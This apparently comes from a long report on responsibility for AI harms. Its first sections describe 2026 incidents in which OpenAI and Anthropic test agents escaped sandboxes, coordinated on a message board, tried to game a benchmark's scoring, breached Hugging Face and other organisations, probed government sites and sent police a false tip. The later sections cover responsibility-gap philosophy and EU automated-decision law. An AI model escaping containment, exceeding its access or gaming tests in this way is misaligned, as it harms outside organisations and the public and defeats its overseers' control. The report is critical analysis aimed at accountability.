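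Employers have a stronger complaint, because they can be liable for disparate impact without having been careless. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An employer can generally defend a screening test by showing that it measures what the job requires, but this is hard if the supplier will not explain how it calculates the scores. Suing the supplier as well brings the party that can explain the scores into court. Mobley's lawyers could have sued both the supplier and an employer.

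## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt while doing the job the airline had given it. In 2026, by contrast, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered the computers of outside organisations, which nobody had asked them to do. *AI agents* are language models connected to tools that let them run commands and carry on with a long task without a person approving each step.

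### The incidents

The largest incident began with a routine test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI was using 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through previously unknown flaws in other software, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be linked to such tests.

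OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, though some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

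Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that Anthropic's models later tried to get into government sites, and that one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

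An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's models had accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

### Who controlled the Hugging Face test

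ExploitGym's developers wrote the tasks, and OpenAI chose to use them with its own version of the scoring program. Some tasks were impossible, which the developers had not intended. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have found the suspicious tasks in its own results before the test began.

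An agent had to supply a hidden code to pass each task. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks, but after reading about the benchmark they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions, but METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how agents obtained the codes, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

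OpenAI had also trained the research model. During one training run that contributed to it, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says this may have made the finished model more likely to use similar methods. The company had switched off its product safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

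OpenAI shared responsibility for isolation because it designed the sandboxes. It had a fair excuse for not knowing about particular flaws in another company's software, but that excuse was much weaker by July because its staff had already seen agents get past the restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
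| 27 June | A security alert came from an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared program | Took the program offline, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
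| 19–20 July | A new alert led them to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI later ran the software on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

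The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June were the nearest equivalent to Vasquez, the backup driver in Tempe. They had a warning and could have recommended stopping. But OpenAI did not publicly blame them, and its report describes failures across the company. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the staff on duty lacked clear enough rules.

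### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI responded publicly on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August, the same day METR published its own. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about US$400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from removals noted in the report.

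The choice of questions was a greater limitation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain in detail how the agents organised themselves, but not why staff had let the June test continue or why managers had resumed testing in July. Those decisions matter most for assigning responsibility, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

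A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access". The comparison is a good one because, after the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined Uber's staffing and supervision as well as its software, and Uber did not set the limits of the inquiry. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. It wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

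### "Rogue", "misconfigured" and other descriptions

The title of OpenAI's first statement said that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident", but not that OpenAI's software had attacked Hugging Face. In the text, OpenAI (2026) said plainly that its models were responsible. It called them "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, which sounds like a fault of temperament, but also said that it had intentionally left its usual safeguards off.

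In August, OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody at the company did tell an agent to attack Hugging Face, but people decided to run the tests without monitors and to resume them after the July outage. OpenAI denied that anyone gave an order, which few people had suspected, and left open whether anyone could have prevented the attack.

The description of Anthropic's tests as "misconfigured" implies that people set them up wrongly, but does not identify which person or company did so. If a testing partner made the error, Anthropic still supplied the models and chose to rely on the partner's set-up. A wrong setting can explain how a model reached a real company's computers, but not why it then attacked them.

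News reports often used the word "rogue". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the attack a "rogue AI incident", which can make it sound like a rebellion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to tales of "rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The word can also count against a company, because a company that already knew its agents were rogue gains little by calling them uncontrollable. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an earlier lawsuit in which a public interest law group accused OpenAI of failing to control rogue agents that it knew about.

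Official statements have also distorted the events in ways that make OpenAI look worse. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI was testing that model internally and never intended to release it. OpenAI failed to contain the model, so a rule that applied only to product releases would not have prevented the attack.

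### Whether to call the software an agent

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, not something a model has inside it. Whether people attribute it depends on the observer and the situation. On this view, it is nonsense to say that a system's agency is increasing. They also think such talk is convenient for companies, because it can move blame from the companies to software that nobody fully understands.

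One of their main targets, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), lists four characteristics that tend to increase agency and avoids defining it strictly. The agents in the ExploitGym test had all four.

| Characteristic | Meaning | In the ExploitGym test |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system gets a goal without detailed instructions for reaching it | OpenAI set the tasks but not the steps |
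| Directness of impact | The system affects the world without a person intervening | Nobody approved individual commands |
| Goal-directedness | The system acts as if it is pursuing a measurable objective | Agents kept looking for a way to pass |
| Long-term planning | The system's decisions build on one another over time | Agents worked for days and reused earlier discoveries |

Chan and colleagues argue that calling a system an agent does not shift any responsibility to it. They compare the system to an employee whose employer is liable for careless hiring. They worry that people who rule out machine agency in advance will fail to notice how much of their own agency they are handing over. They were responding partly to scholars who had written that designers control the behaviour of the systems they build.

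The events at OpenAI count heavily against that last claim. OpenAI trained the models and designed the sandboxes but still lost control of what happened next. Its choice of what to monitor also fits Chan's warning, because it watched many training runs closely but let hundreds of agents work unsupervised for days in a test designed to bring out their most dangerous abilities.

Timaite and Castelle can reply that software can be uncontrollable without being an agent, as when a computer worm spreads in ways its author did not plan. They could also point to OpenAI's follow-up test, which found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. If the setting changes a model's behaviour this much, the company's choice of setting explains the attack better than the model's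 "agency" does. Chan and colleagues could accept most of this, since their four characteristics describe a whole system and not only the model.

The prediction about blame is less well supported. OpenAI wrote at length about a "swarm" and an "ecosystem" of agents, but it admitted that it had missed warnings and said that the incident "should never have occurred". The law group that sued OpenAI used the word "agents" to argue that the company was liable, saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI would also have trouble blaming the software in a Californian civil court, because AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

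Talk of agency can draw attention away from a company even if it does not remove blame. The outside researchers studied what the agents did and why, but not the people who supervised them. The agents' reasoning is absorbing to read. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, stopped, and then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and left. The first agent sounds like Bandura's soldier, who points to an officer's orders. But a language model learns from human writing, so it can produce a familiar excuse without being able to answer for the act.

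People decided to leave the monitors off and to resume testing. An account that describes the agents' actions in detail should give those decisions the same attention, even if some people see a responsibility gap because nobody ordered the attack.

### Pauses, investigations and lawsuits

OpenAI shut down the research model by 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

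California alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If that is correct, either OpenAI did not class the alert as severe or its staff did not follow the new rule. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

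The Medicare incident led to a parliamentary hearing in Australia. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). It has since demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards. Engadget reports that the FTC also asked for marketing material, so it may be comparing what the companies told the public with how they ran their tests.

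Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, but others have sued. The law group filed its case on 29 September and asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the case without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Eight state attorneys general have sued under consumer protection law. California filed its own case on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community.

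California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 incidents public. These were not necessarily successful attacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing its models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A shared problem is a reason to regulate the whole industry, but it does not explain why OpenAI's monitors were off.

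No court had ruled on California's claims by 17 November 2026. The state is seeking penalties of US$2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe US$200,000, but a court could count violations differently. A penalty of US$200,000 would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. California has also asked for an injunction, which could give a judge some control over how OpenAI runs its tests.

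## The dispute over whether responsibility can go missing

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but staff had seen warnings and still resumed the tests, so it is easy to name people who could have acted differently. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which a machine causes harm even though everyone who built and used it took proper care.

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a program to rank waiting patients by urgency. The program adjusts itself every night based on how that day's patients fared. The supplier tested it thoroughly and disclosed its known limits. The hospital ran it alongside its nurses for six months, found that it missed fewer serious cases than they did, and still checks its results every week. A nurse can overrule it.

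One week the program learns a false pattern from an unusual run of mild cases, and it ranks a man with back pain low. He has a torn artery and dies after three hours in the waiting room. The nurse had no reason to overrule the ranking, and even a careful hospital's checks could not have caught the false pattern in time.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has five steps:

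1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does.
3. Some of the harm it causes is therefore not the responsibility of any maker or user.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Nobody is responsible for that harm.

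Matthias starts with ordinary devices. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and anyone who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. A woman who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Some learning machines upset this arrangement more than others. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one, but someone who trains a neural network, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights, can only test it from outside. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, and it keeps changing after it has been tested. Matthias considers having a human expert confirm every result, but objects that people want these machines precisely where no expert is available. He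 also thinks society will not give the machines up, so he concludes that law and morality must find a new way to deal with the gap.

The third step may not follow from the second. A hospital that cannot control each ranking still controls whether to use the program, and it knows roughly how often the program fails. Matthias replies that a statistic does not rule out a particular error and so does not settle who is responsible for it. But people are often held responsible for risks they knew only as probabilities. A driver who speeds through a village and hits someone is responsible even though she did not know she would hit anyone.

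Harms without a culprit are not new. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Matthias argues that learning machines matter because they make such cases much more common.

### Sparrow's weapon that chooses its own targets

Matthias does not defend the fourth step, that the machine is not responsible, but Sparrow (2007) does in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He then asks who could be tried for the war crime.

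The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people. Blaming them for what a truly autonomous system does would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery. Sparrow accepts that this makes officers responsible for what the weapons that existed when he wrote do. But if a weapon really chooses its targets, the officer's orders only influence what it does.

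Sparrow then considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that to be punished it must be able to suffer in a way that moves us, so that if we later found it innocent, we would feel that we had wronged it. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. One that did would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

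Unlike Matthias, Sparrow concludes that we should not use the machines. He argues that a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, because we owe even an enemy that much respect. He allows for the occasional accident but objects to weapons that routinely cause deaths nobody can answer for. This objection does not carry over easily to the hospital, which owes its patients good care and whose program misses fewer serious cases than its nurses did.

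Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but cannot be held fully responsible for them. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because most people would blame the commander who armed the children, and international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15. Sparrow can reply that recruiting children is wrong whatever they do afterwards, whereas an officer may have had good reason to trust an autonomous weapon.

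### Responsibility for taking the risk

Several philosophers argue that people who deploy autonomous machines do have the control that responsibility requires. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and more generally that people can be responsible because they are in command. Sven Nyholm, whose work Danaher discusses in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), points out that we already hold supervisors responsible for what their subordinates do, even though supervisors don't control their subordinates' movements.

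Danaher also sets out an argument by Ezio Di Nucci, using the example of hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget between treatments. If they had divided the money themselves, they would have been responsible for the result. Di Nucci sees no reason handing over the task should change that.

This reply works well when the deployer is reckless. Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs, since using an unpredictable system can itself be careless. But in the triage case, the hospital took a reasonable risk. Its managers are responsible for adopting the program and can defend that decision, but it does not follow that they are to blame for the man's death. If a nurse had ranked the patients and made an honest, undetectable mistake, nobody would have been to blame for that either.

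Königs also argues that we need not worry much about the gaps that do occur. Champagne (2025) disagrees in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*. Robots that decide as adults do but feel nothing would never suffer for their bad decisions, and he thinks most people would rather avoid that combination.

### Whether anything is missing

Daniel Tigard accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible but denies that this leaves a gap. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if we cannot, it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame. The dead man's family may badly want someone to blame. If everyone took due care, Tigard would say that their wish is understandable but that nobody should be blamed.

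*Responsibility gaps and technology*, by contrast, treats the dispute as a new form of an old one about whether responsibility comes before resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes or depends on them. If responsibility doesn't depend on how others feel, the family's anger can simply be mistaken. If our practice of resenting and forgiving one another makes people responsible, anger that persists after everyone knows the facts is harder to dismiss.

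Tigard's argument is most convincing about blame, but blame is only one of the things that could be missing. A European Commission report that Danaher cites lists five. Three concern harm already done: someone to give a public account of it, someone to blame and someone to pay. The other two, a duty to prevent harm and a willingness to take responsibility, concern the future. In the triage case, the hospital's insurer can pay, and the hospital had a duty of care and met it. But the family can ask the nurse only why she did not overrule the program, whereas when a nurse ranked the patients, they could have asked her why she made the man wait.

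### Answering without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener has two proposals for restoring that conversation. In the earlier one, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), he assumes that gaps exist and asks whether a person can close one simply by taking responsibility, much as people give permission by consenting. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this and argues that people have a more limited power to make themselves answerable, before or after the harm.

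The limit is sensible because a promise to answer questions creates a duty to answer them, but it is hard to see how any declaration could make an innocent person deserve punishment. The hospital's medical director could tell the family that she will answer for the death, and she would then owe them an honest explanation. She could also stay silent, or press the nurse to volunteer to answer for it instead, and that pressure would create a moral crumple zone with the nurse's apparent consent.

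Kiener's later proposal, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), does not depend on volunteers. It holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they had no control over it. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite doing nothing wrong. We would be appalled if the driver dismissed the death as bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if he can say little more than that he did his best.

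To explain why, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, a driver who could not prevent a death should do the next best thing, which includes answering for it. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, think the driver is not answerable because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of our reactions to the driver but does not claim to have proved it.

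Under this theory, there are plenty of people who must answer for what AI systems do. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software misreads a brief gap in fog as clear weather and speeds up a self-driving car. The car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car crashes only because of the combination. The engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger duty to explain than the other. Someone who designed a faulty backup system that never came into play need not answer, because it did not contribute to the crash.

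In the triage case, the supplier's engineers and the managers who chose the program both contributed to the death and had a duty to protect patients. So did the nurse, if her failure to overrule the ranking counts as a cause. They all owe the family an answer. Matthias counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions, or if attitudes such as resentment toward them are appropriate. Kiener makes a good case that people can owe an explanation without having had control, but he leaves it possible that nobody deserves blame. The family may also gain little from hearing a dozen people each say that they did their best.

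### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher disputes the common assumption that a responsibility gap is always bad. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which two moral duties conflict and whatever we do leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has a duty to both. Even if she chooses well, she may regret for years that she could not do more for the other patient, and people may blame her unfairly.

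People cope with tragic choices by pretending they are easy, by accepting the burden or by handing the decision to somebody else. Handing it over usually just moves the distress to that person. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine can take over a tragic choice without feeling guilt, but this relieves people of the burden only if we don't then trace the responsibility back to them.

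Danaher rejects Di Nucci's view that delegating a decision doesn't change who is responsible for it. When two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field, the farmers are responsible for choosing the arbitrator but not for where the boundary goes. Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and he warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. He would use social insurance to compensate those harmed.

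The man with the torn artery needed a doctor urgently, and the program made a mistake. Nothing justified making him wait, so his death was not the result of a tragic choice. Danaher's argument would apply if two patients had equally urgent needs and only one doctor was free. A program could then choose between them, and no nurse would have to live with the decision.

Danaher's argument is riskier when governments use it. He says that many decisions about scarce public resources are tragic, and that we may sometimes prefer a system that does not reveal how it weighs competing claims. A department rationing aged care could use the same argument to defend an opaque funding algorithm. But governments help to create scarcity when they set budgets, and an opaque system would make it harder for an applicant to tell a hard choice from a careless one. Danaher accepts that some people will falsely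 claim to face tragic choices, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice.

### Whether an organisation can fill the gap

If no individual is to blame, the hospital itself might be. An organisation may meet List's conditions of control, knowledge and moral judgement even when no single member does. At OpenAI, for example, the May warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. Each person had incomplete information, but the company had the warning and could have set up a better way to pass it on.

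Philosophers who think only individuals can be blamed would not accept this. Baddorf objected that a collective has no consciousness, so a hospital cannot feel guilt or understand what it has done. Fining the hospital would also take money from patients and staff who had nothing to do with the death. On this view, investigators should keep looking for the manager who designed the reporting lines, and should accept that nobody is to blame if every manager acted reasonably.

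A defender of corporate responsibility can reply that a fine gives the next board a reason to improve its procedures. That is a good reason to penalise organisations even if they feel nothing, but it does not settle whether the hospital in the triage case deserves blame, because the hospital as a whole took due care. Blaming an organisation helps when knowledge or carelessness was spread among many people, but not when nobody could have known. The hospital can still apologise, explain and pay, and the family will probably find it more easily than any of the engineers.

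### Whether a machine can

List has extended his account of groups to AI and, according to Danaher, argues that we could treat some AI systems much like group agents and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility, which would remove the gap. If something without a human mind can be responsible, it seems arbitrary to exclude machines merely because they are not human. But a hospital can act on moral reasons because it has people who understand them, whereas the triage program has only its data. It would fail List's test because it cannot make moral judgements.

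Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made a more modest proposal in 2004, which separated accountability from responsibility. A machine could then count as a moral agent with a "mind-less morality", accountable for what it did but not responsible for it. As Schmitz and Bryson describe the proposal, people could censure a misbehaving agent by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it. The hospital could do any of these things to the triage program.

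Schmitz and Bryson think these repairs are useful but misleadingly named. They see little value in treating "fly swatting" as a way of assigning responsibility. Security staff already remove harmful software without thinking they are punishing it, and a program need not have any concept of deletion or any reason to identify with a deleted program. Schmitz and Bryson note that the two positions differ little in practice, because both leave people to supervise the machines and take responsibility.

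Schmitz and Bryson's own test is whether penalties can reliably dissuade an agent. Sparrow required that the agent be able to suffer, but they ask only how it responds to penalties, which avoids disputes about machine consciousness. That response lasts in people, whereas an operator or an intruder can remove it from a program in moments. People can also understand rules and negotiate over them, unlike a dog that fears punishment.

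### Is dissuasion too much to ask?

The test looks too strict for some human cases. Suppose a dying official takes a bribe, knowing that no court will reach her in time. No penalty can dissuade her, but she understands what she is doing and deserves blame for it. Schmitz and Bryson could reply that they are describing people in general, and that rare exceptions do not undermine a system of penalties. That defends the penalties but does not explain why the official is blameworthy, and her understanding of what she is doing seems to explain this better than any fear of prison.

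Editing raises a similar difficulty. If an employer could erase a clerk's fear of punishment overnight with a drug, threatening the clerk would be pointless, but we would still blame him for committing fraud if he understood that it was wrong. Likewise, if a future machine understood moral reasons as well as the clerk does, being editable would not by itself excuse it. A law could also forbid editing the machine.

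Schmitz and Bryson reply that a machine would probably be unsuitable for a government office even if nobody could alter its motives. People can keep one another in check because they have roughly similar powers and motives, whereas an operator can scale up a digital system almost at once. A public service also depends on officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question a bad instruction, and many copies of one program would not supply that variety. These are good reasons not to give a machine an official's job, but they do not show that it could never be a moral agent.

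The condition is therefore more convincing as a rule for institutions than as a general theory of moral agency. Schmitz and Bryson largely intend it that way, since they think the purpose of holding anyone responsible is to maintain or improve society. On that view, blaming the triage program achieves nothing, because it gives neither the program nor the people who run it a reason to do better.

### Gaps that people do not notice

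Blaming the program could also do damage. Schmitz and Bryson describe an ethics sink more precisely as a responsibility gap that people fail to see because they have wrongly treated something as a moral agent. They suggest this can happen when people mistake switching off or modifying a machine for punishing it, or when a machine seems so human that people assume it can answer for itself.

Suppose the hospital announces that it has "suspended" the triage program "pending retraining", as if the program were a doctor. The family might feel that somebody has faced consequences, and so never ask who decided to let the program keep learning while patients depended on it, or whether anyone will review that decision. The announcement hides the fact that nobody was to blame if everyone took due care, but it would hide a person who was to blame if the hospital had skipped its weekly checks. The second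 case is worse, but the definition fits it badly because there is no real responsibility gap to mask. Schmitz and Bryson's looser description, a structure in which responsibility dissipates, covers both cases.

Schmitz and Bryson deny that using AI makes ethics sinks unavoidable, and they want people to regard any institution whose design permits them as negligent. They would expect the hospital to have decided beforehand who would answer for the program, much as ministers answer for departments whose daily work they never see. They call this arrangement a "useful fiction". It gives the family someone with a duty to reply, but it does not make that person the cause of the death, and it would be unfair to punish her as though she were.

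## Laws requiring human review of automated decisions

Schmitz and Bryson want institutions to decide in advance who will answer for a program. Most laws on automated decisions instead require a person to review the machine's output, on the assumption that someone with the power to overrule it will catch its mistakes.

### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

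An organisation may automate the whole decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

The weakness of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The official in the disability benefit example has four minutes a file and confirms whatever score she sees. On a literal reading, her confirmation takes the refusal outside Article 22, and the claimant loses protections that would have applied if the program had refused the claim by itself. This gives an agency that wants to avoid the rule a reason to employ someone just to confirm the program's scores.

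Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European regulators who tried to close this loophole with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office added that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. But a claimant who receives a signed letter cannot tell whether the signer reviewed anything.

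### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union asked whether the decision had already happened before a person saw the file. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether an applicant will repay.

The claimant had applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank in July 2018. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but said that the weight it gave each factor was a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

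The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, it did not owe her that information, and the bank could not give her a useful explanation because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court considered the three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
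2. *The decision must be based solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. *The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It added that a narrower reading would let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between a scorer and a lender.

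This moves the legal decision from the bank clerk to the scoring company. The clerk may still sign the letter and even have the power to approve the loan, but if refusal nearly always follows a low score, her involvement does not protect SCHUFA. The lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

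The same reasoning would help the disability claimant. If the agency refuses nearly everyone who scores below 40, she can argue that the score was the decision, even if an official entered the refusal. Australia's aged-care tool, which assessors could not override, would be an even clearer case if Australia had such a law.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the court counted the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the rule applies, and the lender and the scorer hold the records of how often the lender does so. The right to human intervention is awkward to apply when two companies are involved, because SCHUFA's staff can correct the score, but only the bank's staff can grant the loan, and they cannot explain the score.

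SCHUFA chose which facts counted towards the score. TeamBank commissioned a special scorecard for this type of loan and decided which scores were too risky. Either company could have changed the outcome. The claimant knew her finances but could not tell which facts had counted against her. Before the ruling, the bank was the obvious one to hold responsible for the refusal, although it was less able than SCHUFA to explain it.

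The case then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. TeamBank argued that the score was only one factor among many, but in November 2025, more than seven years after the bank turned the claimant down, the court found that it had relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply. SCHUFA must explain which of the claimant's data affected her score, starting with the most influential, and how different data would have changed it, but it does not have to publish its formula. The court ordered the regional data protection commissioner, who had sided with SCHUFA in 2020, to make SCHUFA give this explanation, though it allowed an appeal.

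Courts in Bamberg and Bremen have also ruled against SCHUFA's automated scoring, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

The wording of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations automate contract decisions even when a person could have made them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the EU's member governments appeared to drop the change from their first draft. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the governments agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but that talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until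 Parliament agrees its own position.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

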